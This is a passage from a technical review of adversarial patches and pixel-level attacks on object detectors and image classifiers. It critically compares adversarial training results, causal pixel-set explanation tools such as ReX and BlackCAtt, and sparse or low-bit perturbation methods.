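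The Fraunhofer group left out the inner step and did not update the training patches as the detector changed. They took the patches from a finished collection or sampled them from its components. This takes much less compute and suits testing whether the components can replace the collection, but the detector trains only against patterns optimised for a different network.

### One patch works as well as 128 components

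The researchers trained the smallest YOLOv7 from scratch on 585 photographs from INRIA Person. Each person's box had a 25 per cent chance of containing a patch, and all patched boxes in a photograph shared the same one. They trained one detector with a single original patch and another with ten. For the detectors trained on components, the program drew random weights from bell curves fitted to the weights of the 375 original patches, so it produced new blends instead of copies. They then tested every detector on 288 other photographs, first without patches, then with grey squares, and finally with all the originals. The table gives some of the mean mAP@.5 scores.

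| Patches used in training | No patch | Grey squares | Original patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| One original | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Ten originals | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Samples from 16 components | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Samples from 64 components | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Samples from 128 components | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Samples from the autoencoder | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
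| Samples from LLE, random forest | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

Training on samples from 128 components raised the detector's score under the original patches from 0.71 to 0.90. Training on a single patch raised it to 0.89, a difference smaller than the 0.02 to 0.03 by which scores varied between test patches. A single patch contains no information about how the other 374 vary, so if it trains a detector as well as 128 components do, the experiment gives no reason to think that the components captured anything beyond what any one example contains. Bayer and colleagues concluded that the computation needed to train an autoencoder is hard to justify.

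More seriously, the top row of the table shows that the originals did less damage than grey squares to the newly trained detector, which scored 0.71 with the originals and 0.61 with the squares. The originals had done far more damage than grey squares to the detector that the group optimised them for, which had the same design but different weights. By this measure, the patches had no adversarial effect on the new detector beyond covering part of the person, so the rise from 0.71 to 0.89 or 0.90 can't show that training overcame such an effect. A sounder test would take the detector that the patches do fool, continue its training on the simplified versions, and then test it on the originals again.

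Part of the improvement probably comes from having more varied training images. Training with patches also raised the score on unpatched photographs, from 0.80 to about 0.85 in most cases, which Bayer and colleagues attribute to the small number of photographs. Kurakin and colleagues had suggested the same mechanism for classifiers, in which adversarial images act as a regulariser that stops a model from memorising its training data. The images therefore help when data are scarce but can slightly reduce accuracy when data are plentiful.

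### Patches as a sign of a person

To check the results on a larger collection, the group trained the same detector on CrowdHuman, whose training set has 15,000 photographs of crowds, and tested it on the INRIA photographs again. They did this twice, first with patches in 25 per cent of the boxes and then with patches in 5 per cent.

| Patches used in training | Share of boxes | No patch | Grey squares | Original patches |
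|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, first run | – | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| One original | 25% | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Ten originals | 25% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Samples from 64 components | 25% | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| None, second run | – | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One original | 5% | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Ten originals | 5% | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Samples from 64 components | 5% | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

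After training on ten patches in 25 per cent of the boxes, the detector scored 0.84 on clean photographs and 0.95 on patched ones, even though the patches cover part of each person. The detector probably learned to treat the patch as a sign of a person, because patches appeared only on people during training. Bayer and colleagues take the same view, writing that such detectors use the patches "as a guidance".

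Kurakin and colleagues found a similar effect in an image classifier and called it label leaking. Their classifier was right on 76.6 per cent of clean images but on 86 to 89 per cent of adversarial ones. The attack used the true label to compute its change to each image, and the change was so predictable that the classifier could infer the label from it. When they switched to an attack that did not use the true label, the effect disappeared. Location can also leak when training a detector. Li and colleagues warn that a patch in a fixed position relative to the box lets the detector infer where the box is, so they place their training patches at random positions.

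When patches appeared in only 5 per cent of the boxes, the detector trained on ten patches scored 0.94 on clean photographs and 0.95 on patched ones. Training on patches no longer harmed its results on clean photographs, but the detector probably still used patches as a cue. Grey squares lowered its score by 0.11, so covering a person still made them harder to find, yet the adversarial patterns did not lower the score at all. The comparison between the two shares is imperfect because, according to the journal version by Bayer (2025) and four co-authors, the group also raised the number of images per training step from 32 to 128. The detector trained without patches also changed slightly between the runs.

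The grey squares help to show what the detectors learned. If patch training had taught them to recognise partly covered people, grey squares should have lowered their scores less afterwards. On CrowdHuman, grey squares lowered the score of the detector without patch training by 0.10 in the first run and 0.12 in the second. For the detector trained on ten patches, the drops were 0.12 and 0.11. The detectors therefore learned something about the patterns. A detector trained on one patch also coped with the other 374, which is good evidence that the patches look alike to a detector. This supports the idea that the patches share a structure, but that structure may only make them recognisable as patches, and may not be what made the first detector miss people.

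The ranking of the simplified versions also changes with the training photographs. Samples from LLE with a random forest gave the worst result on INRIA, 0.80, and the best on CrowdHuman with 25 per cent of boxes patched, 0.97. If one method had captured the harmful features better than the rest, it should have given the best result on both datasets.

### New patches against a trained detector

All the test patches in *Traversing the Subspace* came from the old collection, but someone who wanted to evade one of the retrained detectors could optimise a new patch against it. Lee and colleagues tested this on a YOLOv5 detector that they trained on 50 of their own patches. Before training, patches made it miss 62.1 per cent of objects. After training, the patches it had seen made it miss only 16.2 per cent, but patches optimised against the trained detector still made it miss 58.8 per cent. Detection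 improved almost only for the patches used in training and for squares of random noise, where misses fell from 52.5 to 17.8 per cent. The noise result suggests that a detector can learn to recognise patches by a very general feature, such as a busy square texture. That would explain why one Fraunhofer patch was enough, and why detection did not improve for plain grey squares.

In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) alternated between optimising patches and training the detector over several rounds. They began with YOLOv10b, a recent detector with no patch training, and optimised first-order patches against it. They trained a first-order detector on these patches, optimised second-order patches against that detector, and continued in this way to a fifth-order detector. They ran four versions of the experiment, adding either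 one or three new patches per round and training the detector either on the newest patches alone or on those from all earlier rounds as well.

The design avoids several weaknesses of the earlier study. The researchers tested each round with four patches optimised in the same way but kept out of training. During training, they placed patches at random positions inside the box. In the tests, they also pasted patches at random places in the image, which penalises a detector that takes every patch for a person. They used grey squares as the reference and measured the average precision for people, averaged over the ten strict pass marks. The untrained detector scored 0.59 on clean photographs and 0.52 with grey squares. Training with one new patch per round did almost no harm on clean photographs, where the detectors still scored 0.58 or 0.59.

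In the simplest version, with one new patch per round and no old ones, patches lowered the score by an average of 0.10 more than the grey squares did, and by up to 0.16 more. Every trained detector resisted first-order patches better than the untrained one did, but patches from later rounds did much more damage on average. With three new patches per round and still no old ones, resistance faded after a round. Each detector resisted the patches from its own round better than did the next detector, which had not trained on them. Keeping the old patches in the training set prevented this forgetting, but training still restored only part of the performance that higher-order patches took away. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to harden a detector efficiently against such patches.

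They also tried the patches on 21 other detectors from the YOLOv9 to YOLOv12 families, none of which had been trained on patches. When the old patches stayed in the training set, patches from later rounds tended to do more damage to these detectors, though unevenly. When the old patches were dropped, later patches tended to do less damage, and the decline was steep with three patches per round. The exception was second-order patches, which did significantly more damage than first-order ones. The abstract's claim that higher-order patches generalise better therefore depends on how the defender trains. The researchers suggest that detectors from early rounds may still resemble untrained ones internally, so patches made against them transfer more easily.

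Bayer and colleagues urge caution about these results. They optimised the patches on INRIA photographs but trained and tested the detectors on COCO, and they did not look for the best settings. Each patch took about three and a half hours to optimise, which limited the number of rounds. They can't yet tell whether the contest between patches and detectors would settle or continue indefinitely.

### Updating the patterns during training

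*PBCAT* shows that adversarial training can achieve more when it includes the inner step. Li and colleagues kept updating the patterns as the detector learned, then tested the finished detector with patches optimised against it. For Faster R-CNN, average precision for people under such patches rose from 0.37 to 0.78, while the clean score fell only from 0.96 to 0.95. The gain varied by detector, with the transformer-based DN-DETR rising from 0.02 to 0.56 and the single-stage FCOS only from 0.54 to 0.58. They did not test any YOLO detector. They also used no control patches, so it is unclear how much of the remaining loss comes from covering the person.

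Training on square patches alone did not help, even though the program kept updating them. Faster R-CNN scored 0.35 afterward, slightly below its score without that training. Adding a faint perturbation over the whole image raised the score to 0.73, and simplifying the patches raised it to 0.78. To simplify a patch, the program divided it into 64 small squares and kept only the half to which the detector's loss was most sensitive. When it kept a random half instead, the score dropped to 0.59. So part of a patch can train a detector better than the whole, provided that the part is chosen based on the detector's response. The Fraunhofer group's components and autoencoders, which only match pixels, showed no similar advantage in retraining.

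### Explanations drawn from a fixed set of patches

Components describe only the collection they come from, and the higher-order study suggests that other effective patterns remain after a detector has learned to resist the first ones. Second-order patches also did more harm than first-order patches to detectors that had not been trained to resist patches, so the first round had not found the most damaging patterns even for those detectors. The second-order patches may exploit a different weakness or the same one more effectively, but the study did not analyse the patterns closely enough to show which.

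Rebuilding second-order patches from first-order components could settle whether patches from both rounds rely on the same features. If the rebuilt patches still fool the first-order detector, they probably do. If only the original second-order patches fool it, the components describe only the first round. Until someone runs that test, an explanation based on the 375 patches applies only to those patches and the network they fool.

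Some newer defences use this dependence on particular weights. *AdROD* (2026), a defence for detectors in automated driving, generates many sets of weights instead of training one fixed detector, so a patch has to hide an object from many models at once. In its tests, attackers who knew about the defence could still make patches that worked on the base detector, but the full system remained resistant.

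## Finding the smallest set of pixels responsible

Components describe a whole collection of patches, but researchers can also simplify a single image by removing pixels until only those the model needs remain. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) formalized this idea in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* and built a tool for it, ReX. That paper covers only classifiers, but several of the same researchers have applied ReX to object detectors and used it to make detections disappear.

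### Sufficient and minimal sets

A minimal sufficient pixel set meets two conditions. A model that receives only these pixels, with a plain masking colour everywhere else, still gives its original answer. No smaller selection from the set achieves the same. Let x be the image, S a set of pixels, and x_S the image that keeps S and replaces every other pixel with the masking colour. S is a minimal sufficient set for the model f if

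f(x_S) = f(x), and f(x_R) ≠ f(x) for every R that is smaller than S and contained in it.

Suppose a detector still detects a cat when only the ears and one eye are visible, but not when any part of them is masked too. The ears and eye then form a minimal sufficient set. It may not be the smallest such set, because the paws might also be enough on their own and take up fewer pixels.

Chockler and colleagues call such a set an explanation and base their definition on a formal theory of causes. They treat each pixel as either original or masked and assume that changing one pixel does not affect the others. This holds for image files, where masking part of a photograph leaves the other pixels unchanged. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) describes the assumption as standard among tools that work only from a model's outputs. Such an explanation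 describes only what one model does with masked copies of one image.

For a detector, researchers also have to decide what counts as the same answer. The definition comes from classifiers and covers only the label, but a detector also returns a box. A search that accepts any box labelled "cat" will probably need fewer pixels than one that requires a box in the original position.

### Searching with only the detector's outputs

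An image with n pixels has 2ⁿ possible sets, far too many to test. ReX therefore works from coarse to fine:

1. It divides the image into a few parts and makes copies with different combinations of parts masked.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records which combinations preserve the original answer.
3. It gives each part a responsibility score. A part that is enough alone scores 1, each part of a smallest sufficient combination of five scores 1/5, and a part with no influence scores 0.
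4. It divides the high-scoring parts further and repeats the process, then averages the scores over several random ways of dividing the image.
5. It adds pixels to a fully masked image in order of their scores until the model gives the original answer.

The last step guarantees a sufficient set but not a minimal one, because some pixels added early may be unnecessary once later ones are added. In the classifier experiments by Chockler and colleagues, the sets averaged 3 to 5 per cent of the image. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), another study of classifiers, warns that the model's confidence on such a set can be very low. A detector's confidence on a set may be only just above the threshold, so changing the threshold can change the set.

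Kelly, Chockler and colleagues adapted the search to YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN in *You Only Explain Once* (2023). An image with ten objects normally requires ten searches, so their tool masks parts of all the boxes at once. It ran YOLO an average of 271 times instead of 2,071 for ten objects, and 321 times instead of 3,864 for twenty.

Some of this speed comes from stopping at the first combination of parts that works and discarding the rest, so the order in which the tool tries the parts determines which set it finds. For one person whose whole body was in the picture, it returned only a foot. The foot was enough for the detector, but the face might have been enough too. Kelly and colleagues also limited each explanation to the object's box, assuming that the box contains all the information the detector needs.

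### The masking colour

The masking colour partly determines which pixels can appear in a minimal set, whatever the detector. A pixel that already has that colour looks the same whether it is masked or not, so removing it from a set changes nothing and no minimal set can contain it. A black mask therefore excludes the pure black parts of a black cat, even if the detector relies on the cat's dark outline, while a white mask does not exclude them.

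*3D ReX* (2025), which applies the method to brain scans, describes the choice of neutral colour as open to debate and dependent on the data, the task and the model. Earlier researchers tried constant colours, noise and blurring. According to *I Am Big, You Are Little*, ReX inserts its masking value after the image has been prepared for the model, so a value of 0 does not necessarily mean black. For example, if the preparation subtracts the average colour of the training images, 0 represents that average.

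Grey is not a safe choice either, because the detectors in the Fraunhofer group's transfer study were sensitive to it. It is safer to repeat the search with several masks and put most trust in the pixels found every time.

### Pixels outside the box

BlackCAtt, the tool Navaratnarajah and colleagues used for their attacks, finds an approximately minimal set of pixels responsible for a detection and alters only those pixels. The researchers tested it on YOLOv11, the two-stage Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based RT-DETR, using COCO photographs in which the detector reported exactly one object. They edited the image files directly, without a camera or codec in between.

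They expected the sets to lie inside the detector's boxes, but most extended beyond them:

| Detector | Set at least partly outside the box | Set wholly outside the box |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 62% | 0.9% |
| RT-DETR | 63% | 6.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | about 70% | about 0.4% |

The paper gives 75 per cent for Faster R-CNN, but its percentages for that detector add up to about 106, so the table shows them rescaled to total 100.

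These figures include sets that cross the edge of the box by only a single pixel, so the average share of the set inside the box is more informative. For YOLOv11, this share rose from 53 per cent for the least confident detections to 94 per cent for the most confident, and for RT-DETR it rose from 22 to 85 per cent. Confident detections therefore depend mainly on the object, while weak ones depend more on the surroundings. Some of the pixels outside the box may be unnecessary, since the sets are only approximately minimal.

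Navaratnarajah and colleagues draw a further argument from the Dice coefficient, which measures how well two areas match:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (area of set + area of box)

The Dice coefficient between the pixel sets and the boxes stayed low even for confident detections, at about 0.28 for YOLOv11. This mainly shows that the sets are much smaller than the boxes. A set that fills a tenth of the box and lies entirely inside it has a coefficient of only 2 × 0.1 / 1.1, or 0.18. The researchers took the low values as a sign that detectors rely on context, but a set can score low without including any pixels outside the box.

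Altering the outside pixels gives more direct evidence that they can affect a detection. In a simple test with a single change per image, altering only the part of the set outside the box removed 3.3 per cent of YOLOv11's detections, compared with 7.8 per cent for the part inside. In one photograph, a barely visible blur outside the box made the detector miss a cake, though it had originally reported the cake with a confidence of only 0.27. The researchers did not run a control that altered equally many outside pixels that were not in the set, so the test does not show how much of the effect depends on choosing those particular pixels.

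The successful changes outside the box also covered less area, 948 pixels on average against 3,001 inside, partly because the outside part of most sets is small to begin with. The paper's text reports the same pattern for RT-DETR, but the numbers given there match the Faster R-CNN table. The RT-DETR table shows the reverse, with about 17 pixels outside and 4 inside.

### Removed, changed and spurious detections

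In the main experiment, BlackCAtt searched for the weakest noise that would produce each of three failures: a removed detection, a changed label or a false new detection. The comparison methods added noise to the whole image or to a band along the edge of the box. The table gives the success rates for YOLOv11 when the average change to the pixels had to stay below a fixed limit.

| Where the noise went | Removed | Label changed | Spurious detection |
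|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| Band along the box edge | 11.8% | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| Pixel set, two ReX maps combined | 32.7% | 22.6% | 25.3% |
| Pixel set, peaks of one ReX map | 25.1% | 15.1% | 19.8% |
| Pixel set, peaks of a D-RISE map | 27.8% | 18.8% | 26.4% |

The abstract's figures of 2.7, 3.86 and 5.75 times the baseline come from comparing the best version for each failure with the band. When the limit is instead on the difference between images as measured by a neural network, the ratios are about 3.3, 4.9 and 2.3. Choosing pixels from the set clearly works better than adding noise along the edge of the box, but how much better depends on the measure of change.

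The success rates do not show that the causal ranking is responsible. The last two rows use the same procedure with different maps, and the D-RISE map gave better results than the ReX map for all three failures, even though Navaratnarajah and colleagues say that D-RISE maps are not strictly causal. Both versions select a sufficient set from the map, so that step may matter more than how the pixels were ranked.

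Noise is also a weak baseline for a tool that runs the detector hundreds of times per image, so the researchers compared BlackCAtt with three existing search methods, Square Attack, PRFA and Sparse-RS, on photographs in which YOLOv11 reported several objects. With a tight limit on the average change, BlackCAtt and Square Attack both removed 4.4 per cent of detections, but BlackCAtt needed 164 runs and Square Attack needed 403. When the methods could alter only 0.5 per cent of the pixels, BlackCAtt removed 16 per cent of detections in 189 runs, and Sparse-RS removed 13 per cent in 383.

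They also gave the explanations to the three existing methods. This barely changed the share of detections each removed: Square Attack went from 4.4 to 4.2 per cent, PRFA from 2.5 to 1.9 and Sparse-RS from 13.0 to 13.1. On RT-DETR, Square Attack's rate fell from 8.1 to 4.7 per cent, though its average number of runs fell from 368 to 17. The explanations seem to help a search find an effective region faster, and they made Sparse-RS's changes less visible, but they did not expose weaknesses that the other methods had missed.

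Even in the most favourable row of the table, about two thirds of detections survived. Some probably survived because the noise was too weak to spoil the set. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest another reason: several separate sets may each be enough for the same detection, which philosophers call over-determination. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) shows three minimal sufficient sets for one photograph. BlackCAtt alters only one set per detection, so if a cat's ears and its paws are each enough, altering the ears leaves the paws to support the detection.

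A sufficient set is therefore not always a necessary one. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), also about classifiers, uses the term "complete explanation" for a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary. Navaratnarajah and colleagues expect such sets to make BlackCAtt more successful but have not tested this.

### Pixels that keep an object hidden

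BlackCAtt starts from a correct detection and finds pixels that support it. When studying a patch, the detector already misses the person, and the task is to find which altered pixels keep that person hidden. The same definition does not work here because the answer to preserve is "no person". A fully masked image already gives that answer, so the minimal sufficient set is empty.

The solution is to restore some regions from the clean photograph instead of covering them with a plain mask, leave the adversarial pixels in the others, and run the detector again. A minimal hiding set is a group of altered regions that keeps the person hidden when all other regions are restored, and that contains no smaller group that would do the same.

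The two searches can select different parts of the image. A detector may recognize a person from the face alone when the rest of the image is plain grey, but miss the same person when they have a patch on their chest, because the patch adds a pattern that the grey mask does not contain. Knowing which pixels support the detection therefore does not reveal which parts of the patch suppress it.

An invented example shows how hard the second search can be. A patch has six regions, A to F. Unknown to the analyst, the person stays hidden whenever A and B are both altered or C and D are both altered, while E and F have no effect. The analyst restores the regions singly and then in pairs:

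| Regions restored | Is the person detected? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Any single region | No |
| A and B | No, because C and D still hide the person |
| C and D | No, because A and B still hide the person |
| Any pair that includes E or F | No |
| A and C, A and D, B and C, or B and D | Yes |

Two minimal sets of regions hide the person, {A, B} and {C, D}, and they share no regions. Restoring any single region leaves one set intact, so the single-region tests wrongly suggest that no region matters. The pair tests correct this, because restoring both regions in four of the 15 pairs breaks both sets. Either set alone would retain the patch's full effect, so that measure cannot be used to choose between them.

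A quicker search restores the original pixels one region at a time and puts the adversarial pixels back whenever the detector finds the person again. In alphabetical order, it restores A and B with the person still undetected, has to put the adversarial pixels back in C and D, and then restores E and F, so it reports {C, D}. In reverse order, it reports {A, B}. Both answers are correct, but you can't tell from either one that the other exists.

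If E and F formed a third combination that could hide the person, restoring two regions would never bring the detection back, and the analyst would have to test groups of three. A patch divided into 64 squares has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three. The quicker search needs only 64 tests, but it is certain to find a minimal set only if altering more regions never brings the detection back, and this is not guaranteed for detectors.

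BlackCAtt includes a similar step. After it makes a detection fail, it tries to reduce the strength and area of its noise without restoring the detection. This makes the change smaller but does not show that every remaining pixel is needed. Navaratnarajah and colleagues did not apply the step to patches made by other methods.

### Explanations taken from the attack itself

Rahnama and Tseng (2021), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, use an adversarial perturbation to find the parts of an image that matter to a model's prediction. Their method, AXAI, computes a faint perturbation of the whole image and keeps only the most strongly changed pixels. It then divides the image into segments of similar colour and reports those with the highest density of these pixels. Unlike BlackCAtt, AXAI needs the model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects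 the model's error.

Most of the evidence for AXAI comes from classifiers. When the researchers blurred the top five segments of each ImageNet photograph, the classifier's accuracy fell to 43 per cent, and blurring the next five caused a smaller drop of 22 per cent. They did not report a control with randomly chosen segments. In one example, AXAI picked out the doors of a convertible, and blurring them changed the label to "sports car". The doors distinguished the convertible from the most similar class, but they may not be enough to identify it on their own.

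Rahnama and Tseng show explanations for a YOLOv3 detector that finds buildings in two overhead photographs. The marked segments cover buildings and their outlines but not roads or empty ground. These explanations are plausible, but they took no measurements, and any method that marked the most prominent shapes might produce a similar picture. AXAI also reports as many segments as the user requests, so its explanations are not minimal.

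Cilloni, Fleming and Walter (2023), in *Simplifying Adversarial Attacks Against Object Detectors*, simplify a different part of the problem by ignoring all detector outputs below a chosen threshold. Nearly all the class scores that a detector computes for its candidate boxes are close to zero. For one photograph, 99.98 per cent of the eight million outputs of RetinaNet, a single-stage detector, were at or below 0.05. Their method uses gradients to find the pixels that most affect the remaining outputs, and they call these pixels sensitive regions.

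They tested it on RetinaNet, SSD300, Faster R-CNN and DETR, a transformer-based detector. When each pixel could change only slightly, a standard five-step method lowered RetinaNet's mAP from 0.345 to 0.216, while theirs lowered it to 0.020. For DETR, the standard method lowered mAP from 0.421 to 0.301, and theirs lowered it to 0.235. But the standard method did slightly more damage to Faster R-CNN, lowering its mAP to 0.161, compared with 0.181 for theirs. This contradicts the abstract's claim that the new method is "consistently more effective".

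The results show that most of a detector's outputs can be left out when computing an adversarial change, but not that only a few pixels are responsible. The threshold selects outputs rather than pixels, and the formula then gives a full-sized step to every pixel with any influence on the selected outputs. Averaged over the image, the changes were only 10 per cent smaller than with the standard methods. Cilloni and colleagues did not test whether the sensitive regions alone can preserve a detection, or whether altering only those regions can remove it.

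A map of sensitive regions also depends on the threshold, which people choose separately for each detector. For SSD300, a threshold of 0.5 often excluded every output, so the researchers used 0.1 in one of their comparisons.

### How stable the sets are

The search order is known to affect the results for detectors, as in the example of the person reduced to a foot. ReX reduces this effect by averaging over random divisions of the image, but averaging cannot make a set unique when several different sets are each enough. Navaratnarajah and colleagues knew of no work that counts alternative sets for detectors, as has been done for classifiers. Without such a count, it is unclear how often a reported set is one of many.

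The effect of the masking colour on detectors is less well documented. By definition, the colour can change which pixels are in the set, but Navaratnarajah and colleagues do not compare results with different masks. Their attacks provide a partial check because they alter pixels in the original photograph instead of a masked one. If a detection disappears, the altered pixels mattered in the original photograph, whatever mask was used to find them. If it survives, the mask may have led the search to the wrong pixels, or another set of pixels may have been enough to produce the detection.

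All three detectors in the BlackCAtt study often had sets that crossed the edge of the box, so this pattern is not peculiar to one design. The study gives averages for each detector, but these come from different selections of images, and it does not compare the sets that different detectors produce for the same photograph. For classifiers, *I Am Big, You Are Little* links the size of the sets to how well a model copes with unusual images, which suggests that one model's set may be too small or too large for another. A direct test would show Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR only the pixels that are enough for YOLOv11 and count how often they still report the object.

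## Sparse perturbations and shorter image encodings

The search for a minimal pixel set starts from a finished image and removes pixels. Researchers can also build simplicity into the optimisation, by penalising perturbations that change many regions or by favouring pictures that take few bits to store. All the experiments in this section used image classifiers or small artificial networks, not object detectors, so they offer methods and hypotheses for detectors but no evidence about them.

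### Perturbations confined to a few regions

A common way to perturb a whole image is to look for the smallest total change that produces the wrong label. The change usually spreads over almost every pixel. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, added a penalty that concentrates it. They divided the perturbation δ into square groups, 13 by 13 pixels for ImageNet photographs, and minimised

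loss(x + δ, t) + γ‖δ‖² + τ Σ_G ‖δ_G‖

The loss stays high until the classifier gives the chosen wrong label, t. The γ term keeps the total change small. The τ term, the group-sparsity penalty, adds up the size of the change in every group G, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Suppose an attack needs a change of 3 in one pixel and 4 in another. The squares add up to 25 wherever the pixels are, so their location doesn't affect the γ term. The group penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5 if both pixels are in the same group, but 3 + 4 = 7 if they are in different groups. The optimisation therefore concentrates the change in a few groups and sets many others to exactly zero.

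On ImageNet, this method changed an average of about 52,000 colour values per picture. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method that minimises only the total change, altered about 263,000, nearly the whole picture. Both always produced the wrong label. The abstract says that sparsity comes at the same level of distortion, but on ImageNet the total change rose from 0.68 to 1.06 and the largest single change from 0.030 to 0.075. The claim holds better for the small pictures in CIFAR-10, where the total change was almost the same for both methods.

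Xu and colleagues also deleted the faintest changes from the Carlini–Wagner perturbations until the same number of changed pixels remained. Only 6.7 per cent of the reduced perturbations still fooled the classifier, so the faint changes evidently mattered in combination. A sparse perturbation is therefore a new solution to the same problem, and it does not necessarily use the regions that make the dense perturbation work.

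The researchers argue that sparse perturbations are easier to interpret because they fall on regions that are important for the classification. To measure this, they used a class activation map, a saliency map that shows which parts of an image count as evidence for a given label. They divided the size of the perturbation inside the map's most important region by the perturbation's total size. The average was 0.77 for sparse perturbations and 0.65 for Carlini–Wagner ones. The baseline for these scores is well above zero. If the region covers 30 per cent of the picture, as it did in the group's next study, noise spread evenly over the whole picture would score √0.3, or about 0.55.

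### Promotion and suppression

In *Structured Adversarial Attack*, the label changes from a true class to a chosen wrong one, so a perturbation can work by weakening the evidence for one or adding evidence for the other. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured how much each region does of both. They removed the perturbation from one 13-by-13 square at a time and recorded how far the true label's score rose, d₀, and how far the wrong label's score fell, dₜ. The promotion-suppression ratio compares the two:

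r = log₂(dₜ / d₀)

Squares with r above 1 mainly promote the wrong label, those with r below −1 mainly suppress the true one, and those in between do both. In one picture, the true label is "Japanese spaniel" and the wrong one is "bullfrog". If clearing a square lowered the bullfrog score by 2 and raised the spaniel score by 0.5, r would be log₂(2/0.5) = 2, and the square would count as promoting.

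In that picture, the suppressing squares lay on the dog's face. The promoting squares lay where the activation map for the altered image placed the bullfrog's face. When the researchers chose a different wrong label for the same dog, the promoting squares moved. Where the important regions for both labels overlapped, most squares were both suppressing and promoting. These are individual examples, and clearing one square at a time can't reveal squares that substitute for each other, like regions A to D in the invented patch example above.

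The researchers then ranked the squares by the sum of d₀ and dₜ, discarded the lowest-ranked ones that together made up 30 per cent of the total, and ran each attack again on the remaining squares. The table gives averages for a ResNet classifier. EAD is a variant of Carlini–Wagner that also favours changing few pixels, and IFGSM is a fast method that changes nearly all of them.

| Attack | Colour values changed, before | After | Total change, before | After | Success after |
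|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFGSM | 266,031 | 61,055 | 2.63 | 1.87 | 96.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 268,117 | 21,103 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 100% |
| EAD | 66,584 | 20,147 | 1.52 | 1.23 | 100% |
| Group-sparse | 30,823 | 18,744 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 100% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack still worked with only 8 per cent of its original pixels when those pixels could be readjusted. In the earlier study, deleting pixels without readjusting the rest ruined most of its perturbations. Whether a pixel is redundant therefore depends on whether the others may change. The last row is also evidence against a 2018 claim that the group penalty finds "minimally sufficient regions", because about 40 per cent of the changed values in the sparse perturbations were unnecessary.

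A second restriction worked badly. Xu and colleagues allowed changes only in the region that most supports the true label, so that the perturbation could be explained simply as damage to the evidence for the object. In their example, where the classifier was to label a flatworm "knot", the strongest local change rose from 0.25 to 1.2 because the attack relied on promoting "knot" in another part of the picture, which could no longer be changed. They conclude that the interpretable pattern limits how effective an attack can be. However, their evidence is one illustrated image, and they restricted only the location of the changes. A pattern that suppresses the true label in one place and promotes the target label in another is just as easy to explain, so the stronger change was needed because the attack was confined to the object, not because it had to be interpretable.

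The group also found that the single channels inside a network most disturbed by attacks tended to respond to nameable things such as lamps or beaches. In a preliminary test, switching off ten such channels raised accuracy under a ten-step attack from 41.7 to 60.1 per cent, while switching off ten random ones lowered it to 40.5 per cent. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by about two points. These results link the attacks to recognisable concepts more directly than the maps do.

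### Patterns that people can recognise

These results concern where a perturbation acts, and most perturbations still look like noise. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, attribute this to making each perturbation for a single image, which reveals little about the classifier in general. They instead optimised one perturbation for a whole category, for example to make the classifier label any ostrich a zebra. Across ten pairs of categories, these perturbations changed 81 per cent of unseen test pictures to the intended label for VGG-16, an older classifier, although no colour value could change by more than 15 on a scale of 255. When the researchers lifted that limit and continued until every test picture changed label, shapes typical of the intended category appeared repeatedly in the pattern.

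The researchers developed this into a way of showing what a classifier has learned. They now required the perturbation to push pictures of all kinds towards one label. At intervals, they passed the perturbation itself through the classifier, amplified the areas its deeper layers responded to most, and erased the rest. This produced clear shapes that a person can match to the label, such as nails for "nail", although the procedure never used a picture of that class.

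Akhtar and colleagues use this to dispute the view that classifiers rely on features foreign to human perception. They show that an ordinary classifier contains recognisable features, but it is less certain that faint noise made for a single image uses them. Their method requires one pattern to work across all images, which averages out whatever is peculiar to each, and its repeated amplification favours compact shapes. The published patterns are also representative examples with the label printed beside them, which makes them easier to recognise.

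### Counting the bits in a picture

Sparsity treats a perturbation as simple if it changes few regions, even if those regions contain dense noise. Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues (2022), in *When Less Is More*, measure the simplicity of the picture's content. Their method, SimpleBits, relies on a generative model G, a network that has learned from ordinary pictures how probable any given picture is. An ideal code spends −log₂ p bits on an outcome with probability p, so an outcome with a probability of 1/8 costs three bits. For a picture x with d colour values, this gives

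bits per dimension = −log₂ p_G(x) / d

With a model that assigns probabilities to images, a black square takes far fewer bits to encode than a cluttered photograph. Researchers first noticed this as a problem, because the models gave high probabilities to simple images unlike any in their training data, but SimpleBits makes use of it.

To explain the answer of a trained classifier f, the method searches for a simplified picture x_sim that minimises

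L = L_grad + L_pred + λ · (−log p_G(x_sim))

- The λ term is the encoding length. A larger λ gives a simpler picture.
- L_pred measures how far the classifier's output for x_sim differs from its output for the original. It makes the same comparison with a weakened copy of the classifier, whose weights the researchers multiply by factors between 0.8 and 0.95 to imitate forgetting.
- L_grad compares which weights the weakened copy would need to restore to recover the original answer, once with the original picture as input and once with x_sim. It is small when both pictures call for the same repairs.

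Without L_grad, the search could accept any simple picture that produces the right output, even if the network processed it quite differently from the original. In practice, the search also applies L_grad and L_pred to blends of the original and simplified pictures, to avoid drifting too far from the original.

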